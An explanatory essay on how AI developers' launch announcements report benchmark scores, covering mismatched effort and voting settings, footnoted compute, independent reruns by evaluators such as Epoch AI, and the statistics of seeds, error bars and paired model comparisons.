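GPT-4 leads by more than two points in the first two rows. Gemini leads only under Google's variant, which did not improve GPT-4's score over ordinary voting. Comparing Gemini's 90.0% with GPT-4's 87.3% would have been defensible, since both scores come from the method that worked best for each model. The launch table instead compared Gemini's 90.0% with the score GPT-4 got using the standard method.

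xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a bar chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. The Grok bars had a pale section on top for a majority vote over 64 answers, which brought Grok 3 to 93.3%. The bar for OpenAI's o3-mini had no pale section, although xAI showed it at its high effort level (a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers). OpenAI staff objected on social media. With one answer each, o3-mini was ahead of both Grok 3 reasoning models.

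Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of the same kind. OpenAI had used pale sections when it launched o1 in September 2024. Voting over 64 answers raised o1's score on the 2024 competition from 74% to 83%. But that chart showed only OpenAI's own models, and each bar had both parts, so readers could compare the models under the same settings.

### Claims that depend on a footnote

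Anthropic gives applicants for one engineering job a difficult two-hour exam. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model scored higher within the time limit than any human candidate ever had. A footnote adds that this result used "parallel test-time compute", in which the model makes several tries and a selection method picks among them. Without the time limit, the model equalled the best human candidate. The page doesn't give a score for a single try within two hours, which would be the closest match to what the applicants did.

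Anthropic had handled a similar case better six months earlier. Its launch table for Claude Sonnet 4 gave two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model scored 72.7%, or 80.2% when it made several attempts and a scoring program chose one. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1%, so readers could see that Sonnet 4 led by 3.6 points without the extra attempts and 11.1 with them.

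Footnotes can also make a comparison fairer. Another footnote on the Opus 4.5 page reports that Anthropic improved the hosting of a test to reduce infrastructure failures. This raised the scores of two rivals, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, above those their developers had published. A methodology note lists the reasoning budget, context length, effort level and sampling settings, and states that most scores are averages over five trials. The exam result is a problem because the claim in the main text would probably have been weaker without the method described in the footnote.

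In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous replies from two models and vote for the better one. The rating placed Maverick second. Meta attributed it to an "experimental chat version" and disclosed in small print elsewhere that it had optimised this version for conversation. The downloadable model was a different version. Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable model to the ranking, where it came 32nd. Meta had trained the two versions differently, so matching their inference settings could not have closed the gap.

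### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said in the launch video that the result used "aggressive test-time compute settings", but OpenAI did not say how many samples or tokens that meant. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, ran the model and got about 10%.

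Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 private problems to 290. An OpenAI employee then said that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, so it was slightly different from the December model. Nobody outside OpenAI could say which of these differences accounted for the 15-point gap. The December results also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the 25% figure.

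### Grok 4.6 at high, its rivals at max

By 2026 most leading models had several effort levels, and companies had begun to print them. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from the company formerly known as xAI, labels almost every bar in its charts. Most show Grok 4.6 at "high" and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at "max". High is not Grok's top level. The card also gives results at the next one up, "xhigh", for four tests:

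| Test | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh | A rival ahead of Grok at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 (programming) | 69.9% | 70.8% | Fable 5, 70.5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 65.9% | 67.0% | GPT-5.5, 67.0% |
| EEBench (circuit design) | 53.0% | 60.0% | Fable 5, 54.2% |
| CADBench (mechanical design) | 87.8% | 88.4% | Opus 5, 90.6% |

At xhigh effort, Grok overtakes its rival on two of the tests and ties on a third. The mismatch therefore makes the company's own model look worse, whereas the earlier mismatches by Google and xAI made their own models look better. Under Dodge and colleagues' rule for tuning budgets, Grok's wins at high effort are fairly safe, but its narrow losses are doubtful. Its wide losses are probably real. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, it scores 26.0% against 43.5% for Opus 5, and xhigh did not raise its score by close to 17 points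 on any of the four tests.

Extra effort does not always help. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports the model's scores on two sets of visual puzzles at all four levels:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.8% | 27.6% |
| Medium | 87.5% | 61.3% |
| High | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Xhigh | 87.0% | 67.1% |

Settings above medium make no difference on the easier set. On the harder one, moving from low to medium adds almost 34 points, while moving from high to xhigh adds only two. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 sometimes scores worse at max than at a lower level.

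Setting every model to the same label would not equalize their budgets either, because each company defines "high" for itself. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that, on a test of long office projects, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, while Opus 5 at max took about 103 and read four times as many tokens. Controlled experiments with token budgets show more clearly how much such differences matter.

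The card discloses that some of its bars differ in other ways. On several tests, Grok ran in SpaceXAI's own scaffold and the rival models ran in theirs. The label "Fable 5 (max, with fallback)" means that a second model answered when Anthropic's safety filters blocked a request, so the bar combines the work of two models. The card also discloses that the makers of the programming tool Cursor, who ran CursorBench, had helped develop Grok 4.6 and supplied data from Cursor's users for its training.

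The launch announcement is less careful. The opening chart in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) gives effort levels for the rivals but none for Grok 4.6. A table further down labels it "High" and puts the best score on each test in bold. Grok has the best score in three of the ten rows, covering office tasks, long office projects and legal work. The table has no column for Opus 5, which had been out for almost three weeks. According to the card, Opus 5 beats Grok on the first two, by 1849 to 1753 and 1715 to 1577. (These are Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses as in chess.)

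The table also gives Fable 5 a score of 63.6% on FrontierCode, another programming test. The card lists 64.9% for Fable 5 and 63.6% for Opus 5, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

Commentators omit or misstate further details. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, explains that both figures circulated as Grok's Terminal-Bench score, but 26.0% is from Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 88.4% is from Terminal-Bench 2.1. He also notes that results at the high setting were compared with results at max. However, he writes that Grok leads only on CursorBench, while the card ranks it first on several other benchmarks, including OfficeQA Pro and the legal test.

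### Four launches in one week

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within a few days. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared their announcements and found very little information about the scaffolds, prompts, tools and sampling behind the scores. On DeepSWE, the companies reported 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A reader who ranked the companies by these scores would put Meta first and Anthropic last, 6.3 points behind Google.

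The older Fable 5 scores 70.0% on DeepSWE v1.1 in the Grok 4.6 card, higher than its successor's 67.4%. A difference in set-up seems a more likely explanation than Anthropic having released a model that is worse at programming.

Google and Meta did publish methodology pages, and these show where the rivals' columns came from. Both took competitors' DeepSWE scores from the public ranking of Datacurve, which runs the benchmark, and Google copied a score for Opus 5 directly from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table repeats whole runs of numbers from Anthropic's. Marie has no objection to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the procedure is the same. He showed that the procedures can't all have been the same by looking up older models in two of the tables:

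| Test and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Meta's figures are higher than Anthropic's on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, and lower on OSWorld, a test of using a computer. Both companies' tables show Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. But comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 20 points.

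### The Opus 5.5 page

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presented a model that "costs 40% less to run than Opus 5" and performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, objected to the comparison with Opus 5. The largest improvement was on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on the command line, where the score rose from 29.0% to 58.7%. According to Maier, Anthropic states on the page that it tested at maximum effort but does not give the effort level for the Opus 5 column. If Opus 5 ran at a lower level, part of the improvement would come from the setting. Maier stresses that he has found an omission and has no evidence that it was intentional.

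The omission is weaker evidence than it may seem. The sentence about maximum effort could cover both columns. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have produced the Opus 5 column just for this launch, since its 26.9% on AutomationBench had already appeared in the Fable 5.1 announcement. The row that Maier singles out may have come with a qualification, because Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, prints that test's name with a raised 3, as if for a footnote.

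Independent results suggest that the new model is better. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched the overall score of Opus 5 at max effort for a little over a fifth of the cost. These tests do not show how much of the 30-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science comes from a better model.

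The same article points to a clearer mismatch: the 40% saving and the benchmark scores come from different effort settings, so a customer cannot get both at once. The saving applies at the default setting, which Anthropic had lowered from high effort to medium. The scores come from maximum effort, where Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more to run.

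### Each model at its best

Companies can reasonably defend unequal settings because the aim, as with elicitation, is to show what each model can do, and customers will normally use the settings that suit the model. SpaceXAI, for example, writes that the scores it reports for rivals' models are the best published by those rivals or anyone else.

Comparing models by their best scores is defensible only if someone has tried equally hard with every model, and Marie doubts that anyone has. A company may search through configurations for its new model and run it in the newest scaffold, while using older scores from a public ranking for its rivals. Even a developer's own figure can be too low, as Anthropic's rerun of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 shows. A model's best score is also of little use to a buyer who can't afford the settings that produced it.

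Instead of choosing one setting, a company can plot the score at every effort level against the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* includes such charts, which support claims that a single score could not. On CursorBench, for example, Opus 5 at max effort comes within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 at its lowest effort level passes more tasks than any other model in the comparison does at any level, so a mismatch in effort can't explain that lead. The SpaceXAI card has similar charts for CursorBench. The scores in these charts still depend on the scaffold. A footnote on the Opus 5 page gives the scaffold, the number of attempts and the fallback model for one test.

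### Epoch AI's test of reported scores

These cases are the ones that people complained about, so they say little about how often companies inflate their scores. Epoch AI looked at this more systematically. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on the science test GPQA-Diamond with the average from its own runs. For each model it calculated

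z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move a score. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and the test counts it as significant. The last column multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to give the smallest gap that would have counted:

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Gap | Smallest significant gap |
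|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the gaps is significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and that nothing suggested developers had secretly used majority voting.

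The first conclusion holds for large exaggerations, but the test is too weak to rule out small ones. If a developer's method added five points to a score with a standard error of 2.6, the test would detect the boost only about half the time. The boost would have to exceed seven points for the test to detect it four times out of five. Voting often adds less than that. In OpenAI's results for its first reasoning models, voting over 64 answers raised o1-preview's score on these questions from 73.3% to 78.3%, and o1's from 77.3% to 78.0%.

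Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. Seven coin tosses give six or more heads about 6% of the time, so this may be chance. The seven exclude Mistral, which had published no score. For Mistral, Epoch AI used a score from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

The same data allow a stricter test. Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect the luck of which questions are in the benchmark, since they are about as large as one would expect from having only 198 questions. For Opus 4.1, √(0.732 × 0.268 / 198) is 3.1 points, and Epoch AI used 3.2. Both sides used the same questions, so that luck can't explain a gap between their scores. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, which probably leaves less than a point of error in its averages. The developer's score also has error, and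 outsiders often don't know how many runs it comes from.

The test also covers only one model per developer on one multiple-choice benchmark. Larger gaps have occurred before. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. That gives a z of 3.3, well past the threshold. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but says the specific differences are hard to identify because testers often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

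So a reader can mostly trust these developers' recent GPQA scores to within about five points. This is reassuring for ordinary question-and-answer tests, but much less so for scores from voting over many answers or from agents with different scaffolds, which caused most of the disputes.

### How independent evaluators set up their tests

Epoch AI applies the same rules to every model in the benchmarks it runs itself. It uses the version trained to follow instructions and leaves the system prompt empty. On its science and mathematics questions, it asks for step-by-step reasoning and gives no worked examples. It uses each provider's default temperature, so temperatures may differ between models. It publishes code very close to what it ran and, for some tests, a log of every reply and how the software scored it.

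A fixed procedure can still put some models at a disadvantage, for example by giving no credit to replies that don't end in the required format. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options.

Artificial Analysis combines the results of nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out how it runs version 5.0:

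| Test | Tasks or questions | Runs of each | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% |
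| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The company also publishes its prompt templates and rules for extracting answers, and it lists the effort level with a model's score, as in "Opus 5 (max)". Where a test allows several runs, the company averages the results. Five of the nine tests are at least partly private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions but also prevents outsiders from reproducing the whole index.

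Readers need the index's version number here too. Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, but in September the better Opus 5.5 came first with 58. The models had not become worse, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the tests in between.

Reporting the basic settings takes little space. *Grok 4.6*, a results page from Vals AI, another independent evaluator, lists a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95, an output limit of 500,000 tokens and high reasoning effort beside the model's overall accuracy of 71.82%. It also gives the margin of error (0.75 points) and the cost of each test ($1.61).

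## Seeds, repeated runs and error bars, 2024 and 2025

Few launch announcements give a margin of error like the one Vals AI prints. Leaving it out began to matter more in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 made reasoning models popular. These models write long reasoning before they answer, and their developers usually sample the text instead of using greedy decoding. A random choice early in a reply can change the method and the answer, so the score varies from run to run.

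Researchers were also moving to smaller tests. Many tested reasoning models on AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, reported the scores from 64 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024. This reasoning model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on examples that DeepSeek prepared with the help of R1. Its scores ranged from 20.0% to 43.3% and averaged 31.2%. Two of these runs picked at random have a one-in-three chance of differing by ten points or more, so a developer who ran the unchanged model twice would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing a gain that large.

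### Two sources of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A score can then be off for two reasons. The questions may happen to suit the model, and the model may happen to be lucky in its answers. If the benchmark has n questions and the tester averages K answers to each, the variance of the score is

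Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Here x is the model's chance of getting a question right, and Var(x) measures how much that chance varies between questions. E[σ²] is the variance of a single answer, averaged over questions. For a right-or-wrong question, that variance is x(1 − x). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Only the second term contains K, so extra runs reduce the variance from random answers but not the variance from the choice of questions.

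With one answer per question, the two terms always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. For 30 questions and an average score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from 32% to 68%.

What repeated runs can achieve depends on how the two terms divide. Miller works out a case in which the model's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[σ²] 1/6. On 30 questions that gives:

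| Runs averaged | Error from sampling alone | Error from both sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 points |

The middle column is for readers who want to know whether a rerun on the same questions would give the same score, and the right-hand column is for those interested in how good the model is at problems of this kind.

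The 64 runs of the small DeepSeek model give a similar result. Their standard deviation is 5.9 points, and a single run scoring 31.2% should have a total standard error of about 8.5 points. Subtracting the variances leaves about 6 points for the choice of questions, so run-to-run variation and the choice of questions each account for roughly half of the variance.

Miller warns against treating 64 runs of 30 questions as 1,920 independent answers, because answers to the same question share its difficulty. Doing so would give the 50% model a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 5.4. The same problem arises when a benchmark asks several questions about one passage. When Miller allowed for this grouping on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model tripled.

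People who cite AIME scores nearly always mean them as evidence of general mathematical ability, so the first term usually matters, even though nobody drew the questions at random. A reader who cares only about those 30 questions can ignore it, and that is the right way to judge whether a published score reproduces.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, much of the luck in the questions cancels out, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores question by question and calculating the standard error of the differences:

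Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) / n

The last term is the reduction in variance. It grows with the covariance, which is larger the more the two models tend to score low on the same questions.

Suppose model A gets 19 of 30 questions right and model B gets 14 (invented numbers):

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 13 | 6 |
| A wrong | 1 | 10 |

A leads by 16.7 points. If we knew only the two totals, the standard error of that lead would be 12.7 points. Pairing the answers reduces it to 8.4, which puts the lead at 1.98 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96.

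This result is less secure than it looks, because the models disagreed on only seven questions. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split of six to one or more extreme, in either direction, would happen 12.5% of the time. The normal approximation behind the 1.96 gave a figure of just under 5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make this objection to Miller's approach in general. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation when there are many questions.) They simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The interval also fails when the score is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 30 questions on a test correctly has a standard error of zero, which would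 imply that it never makes mistakes.

For a single score they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95%. For 29 right answers out of 30, the standard interval runs from 90.2% to an impossible 103.1%, and Wilson's from 83.3% to 99.4%. For 15 out of 30 the two are almost identical. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works on benchmarks with thousands of questions, and they too advise pairing, with a Bayesian method. So the dispute is about which formula to use on small tests, and it matters most for very high scores, very low scores and pairs of models that rarely disagree.

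Neither formula can make up for a shortage of questions. Miller also calculates how large a gap a test can detect four times out of five:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n)

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' chances. With chances spread evenly and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, ω² is 1/12. (Miller puts it at 1/9, apparently through a slip in the subtraction, and so asks for 969 questions to detect a three-point gap between models with no sampling noise. The corrected figure is about 727.) On 30 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 33 points with one run of each model, 17 with ten runs and 15 with 64. A model and a retrained version of it will usually agree more than this, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but AIME alone is poor evidence that one model is generally better than another by five points.

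### Which gains survived ten runs

In early 2025 many small teams took one of DeepSeek's distilled models, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and announced a higher AIME score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked these claims. They began by listing how each developer had run AIME 2024. Some of the entries:

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Token limit | Runs averaged |
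|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, four sizes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| s1.1-32B | 0 | not listed | 32,768 | 64 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |
| MiniMath-R1-1.5B | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |

They then ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 seeds each, on AIME 2024 (30 questions), another competition called AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH500 (500 problems). The paper puts the standard deviation between seeds at 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure can't be right for AIME. If a model's answers to the 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points, and no AIME 2024 result in the paper's main table has one above 8.9. Fifteen points is probably the difference between the best and worst runs.

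Next they varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, and then varied top-p in the same steps, with the temperature at 0.8. Average scores changed by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 with top-p. Raising either setting generally improved scores, but higher temperatures also made them less stable.

Part of this movement is chance. Each AIME average came from ten runs, so if those runs varied as much as Zhu's, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, each average has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Eleven such averages would typically span about 6 points even if the setting had no effect. The temperature effect, at up to 15 points, is clearly larger than that. For top-p, the steady upward trend is better evidence of an effect than the 8-point range.

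The paper recommends comparing models at the temperature and top-p that suit each best. By the same arithmetic, however, a tester who tries eleven temperatures on AIME, with ten runs each, and keeps the best result will gain about 3 points on average from luck alone. The advice is sound only if testers tune these settings on other questions, as NAAIMES recommends.

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same software, using ten seeds for the small competitions and three for the larger tests. The table compares seven retrained models with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The standard errors of the gains can be calculated from the spread between single runs, which the paper reports.

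| Retrained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Standard error | Gain on AIME 2025 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 2.6 | +8.0 | 2.1 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 2.0 | +4.7 | 2.0 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.3 | +1.7 | 2.6 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | 2.4 | +1.7 | 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | 2.1 | +2.4 | 2.6 |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 2.1 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but those gains disappeared. Ten runs were enough to detect an improvement of that size on AIME, and they showed none. Light-R1, a retrained version of the 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53.0%, about the same as the original's 52.3%. The two L1 models also did no better than the original, but their developers had trained them mainly to write shorter answers.

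DeepScaleR's gain is real, and it appeared again on the 2025 questions. The paper calls FastCuRL's gains modest and says that STILL-3 showed no significant improvement. That seems to understate STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024, which is 2.6 standard errors. With so many models in the comparison, one gain of that size might be luck, but it is still some evidence of improvement. The paper goes further in its opening figure, where it dismisses all the improvements because they fall within the range of the original model's scores. That range describes single runs, and averages of ten runs vary only about a third as much.

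DeepSeek's own published scores held up well:

| Model | DeepSeek, AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill, 7 billion | 55.5% | 52.3% | 54.4% |

Reinforcement learning appeared to help more when it started from a model that had not already been trained on R1's outputs. Oat-Zero raised the MATH500 score of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64.3% to 79.4%, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9%. Supervised training on larger models' written reasoning produced gains too large for the choice of seed to explain. OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

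The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning overfits, because gains were often smaller on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. The evidence for this is weak for the models in the table above. FastCuRL's gain was 2.9 points smaller on AIME 2025, with a standard error of 2.9. The evidence is stronger for LIMR, which scored 10.0 points above its base model on the 2024 questions but 0.9 points below it on the 2025 questions. However, the 2025 questions were much harder for the base model, which got 8.7% of them right, compared with 20.7% of the 2024 questions, so overfitting may not be the whole explanation.

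### Does the evidence show "strategic overclaiming"?

The paper by Zhu and colleagues, subtitled *Strategic Overclaiming of LLM Reasoning Capabilities Through Evaluation Design*, covers 20 reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The standard set-up averaged 64 runs, each with a new seed, and the experiments changed one thing at a time.

The first was the number of runs. Zhu and colleagues used the 64-run average as a reference and found that an average over 32 runs was generally about one point away from it. This gap slightly understates the error, because the 32 runs are among the 64.

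They also tried averaging 16 runs that all used the same seed. For the smallest model, the average stopped changing after one or two runs because the software was producing the same outputs again. A score reported as "averaged over 16 runs" may therefore reflect only one or two independent results. Across 16 different fixed seeds, the 7-billion-parameter model scored as high as 65.0% on AIME 2024 and the 14-billion-parameter model as low as 58.1%, although the larger model scores about 15 points higher on average.

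Several versions of AIME circulate, and they differ mainly in how they handle diagrams. One includes the drawing code for each figure, while another leaves out figures that aren't needed for the solution. Changing the version moved scores by up to 3.9 points. That was the largest difference among many comparisons, but it is nearly four standard errors, so the effect is probably real.

The order of the answers mattered more. GPQA-Diamond doesn't specify where the correct answer goes, and some harnesses always put it first, as option A. Rearranging the option letters while keeping the correct answer first changed scores by 5.0 to 16.0 points, depending on the model. Moving the correct answer to B, C or D changed them by 1.1 to 12.4 points. When the correct answer was always A, all four DeepSeek models in the study scored 2.2 to 6.5 points above DeepSeek's published results.

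The smaller effects that Zhu and colleagues report are doubtful. They judged each change against a baseline, the difference between two runs of the same set-up. On AIME 2024 this baseline was 0.0 for 18 of the 20 models. Two independent averages of 64 runs each would not agree so closely. For the smallest model they should typically differ by nearly a point, and elsewhere the paper gives that model's average as 29.1% instead of 31.2%. The repeats may have reused the same random numbers. With a baseline of zero, almost any difference looks like an effect, so the changes of one or two points from moving the instruction or splitting the model across two processors could be chance.

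The word "strategic" would be justified only if the paper showed that developers' claims were too high and that they chose their settings to inflate them. The introduction says that the authors had trouble reproducing the results of models built on DeepSeek's, even with the original code, but no table compares those claims with the paper's reruns. The only published scores it compares are DeepSeek's, which were accurate on AIME and low on GPQA. The paper gives no evidence of motive, and its description of the decisive settings as "frequently overlooked due to their subtlety" suggests carelessness more than strategy. The authors also had a stake in the results, since several of them developed TinyR1, one of the models tested.

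The data show that a developer could deliberately gain five points without training anything. The reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues are better evidence that some developers overclaimed, but they don't show intent either.

### Greedy decoding or averaged samples

If sampling makes scores unstable, the obvious remedy is greedy decoding, which gives nearly the same output every time and needs only one run.

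Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared the two approaches on seven models from before the reasoning era. For mathematics and programming they averaged 128 samples per question at a temperature of 1, with no top-p limit:

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5% | 83.8% | 89.6% | 84.1% |
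| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4% | 81.7% | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 36.4% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5% | 73.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6% | 64.4% | 58.5% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9% | 42.0% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in every comparison on GSM8K and HumanEval, but the gap varied enough between models to change their ranking. Qwen2-7B dropped from third to fifth on GSM8K, and Llama-3-8B from fourth to sixth on HumanEval. Multiple-choice scores changed much less, and on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, most models did slightly better with sampling.

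A setting that gives a higher score can measure a model less accurately. The 2024 preprint by Song and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper, includes a GSM8K question about a boy who pays $60 for ten karate classes. His parents won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 for each class he attends. He has to attend six, so the correct answer is that he can miss four. Under greedy decoding Qwen2-7B answers 4 and is marked correct, while 89% of its 128 samples are wrong. The greedy reply gets the right number by accident, because it works out that each class costs $6 and then subtracts that 6 from 10, though the preprint presents this as a success for greedy decoding. The sampled average gives the model about a tenth of a mark for this question, which is much closer to what it can do.

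Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller argues more generally against changing the temperature. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above a half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. On 30 questions the standard error is 9.1 points, the same as for one sampled run, and repeating the run doesn't reduce it. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average is 67% with sampling and 75% at temperature zero.

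DeepSeek gave up greedy decoding because it made long replies more repetitive and results varied a lot between checkpoints, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model. The report gives no figures for this, but the temperature sweep by Hochlehnert and colleagues is consistent with it. DeepSeek instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with at most 32,768 tokens per reply, and averaged the results over 64 answers per question for AIME and GPQA, 16 for MATH-500 and 8 for a programming test. It reported majority voting separately, which distinguishes R1-Zero's 77.9% average on AIME from its 86.7% with voting.

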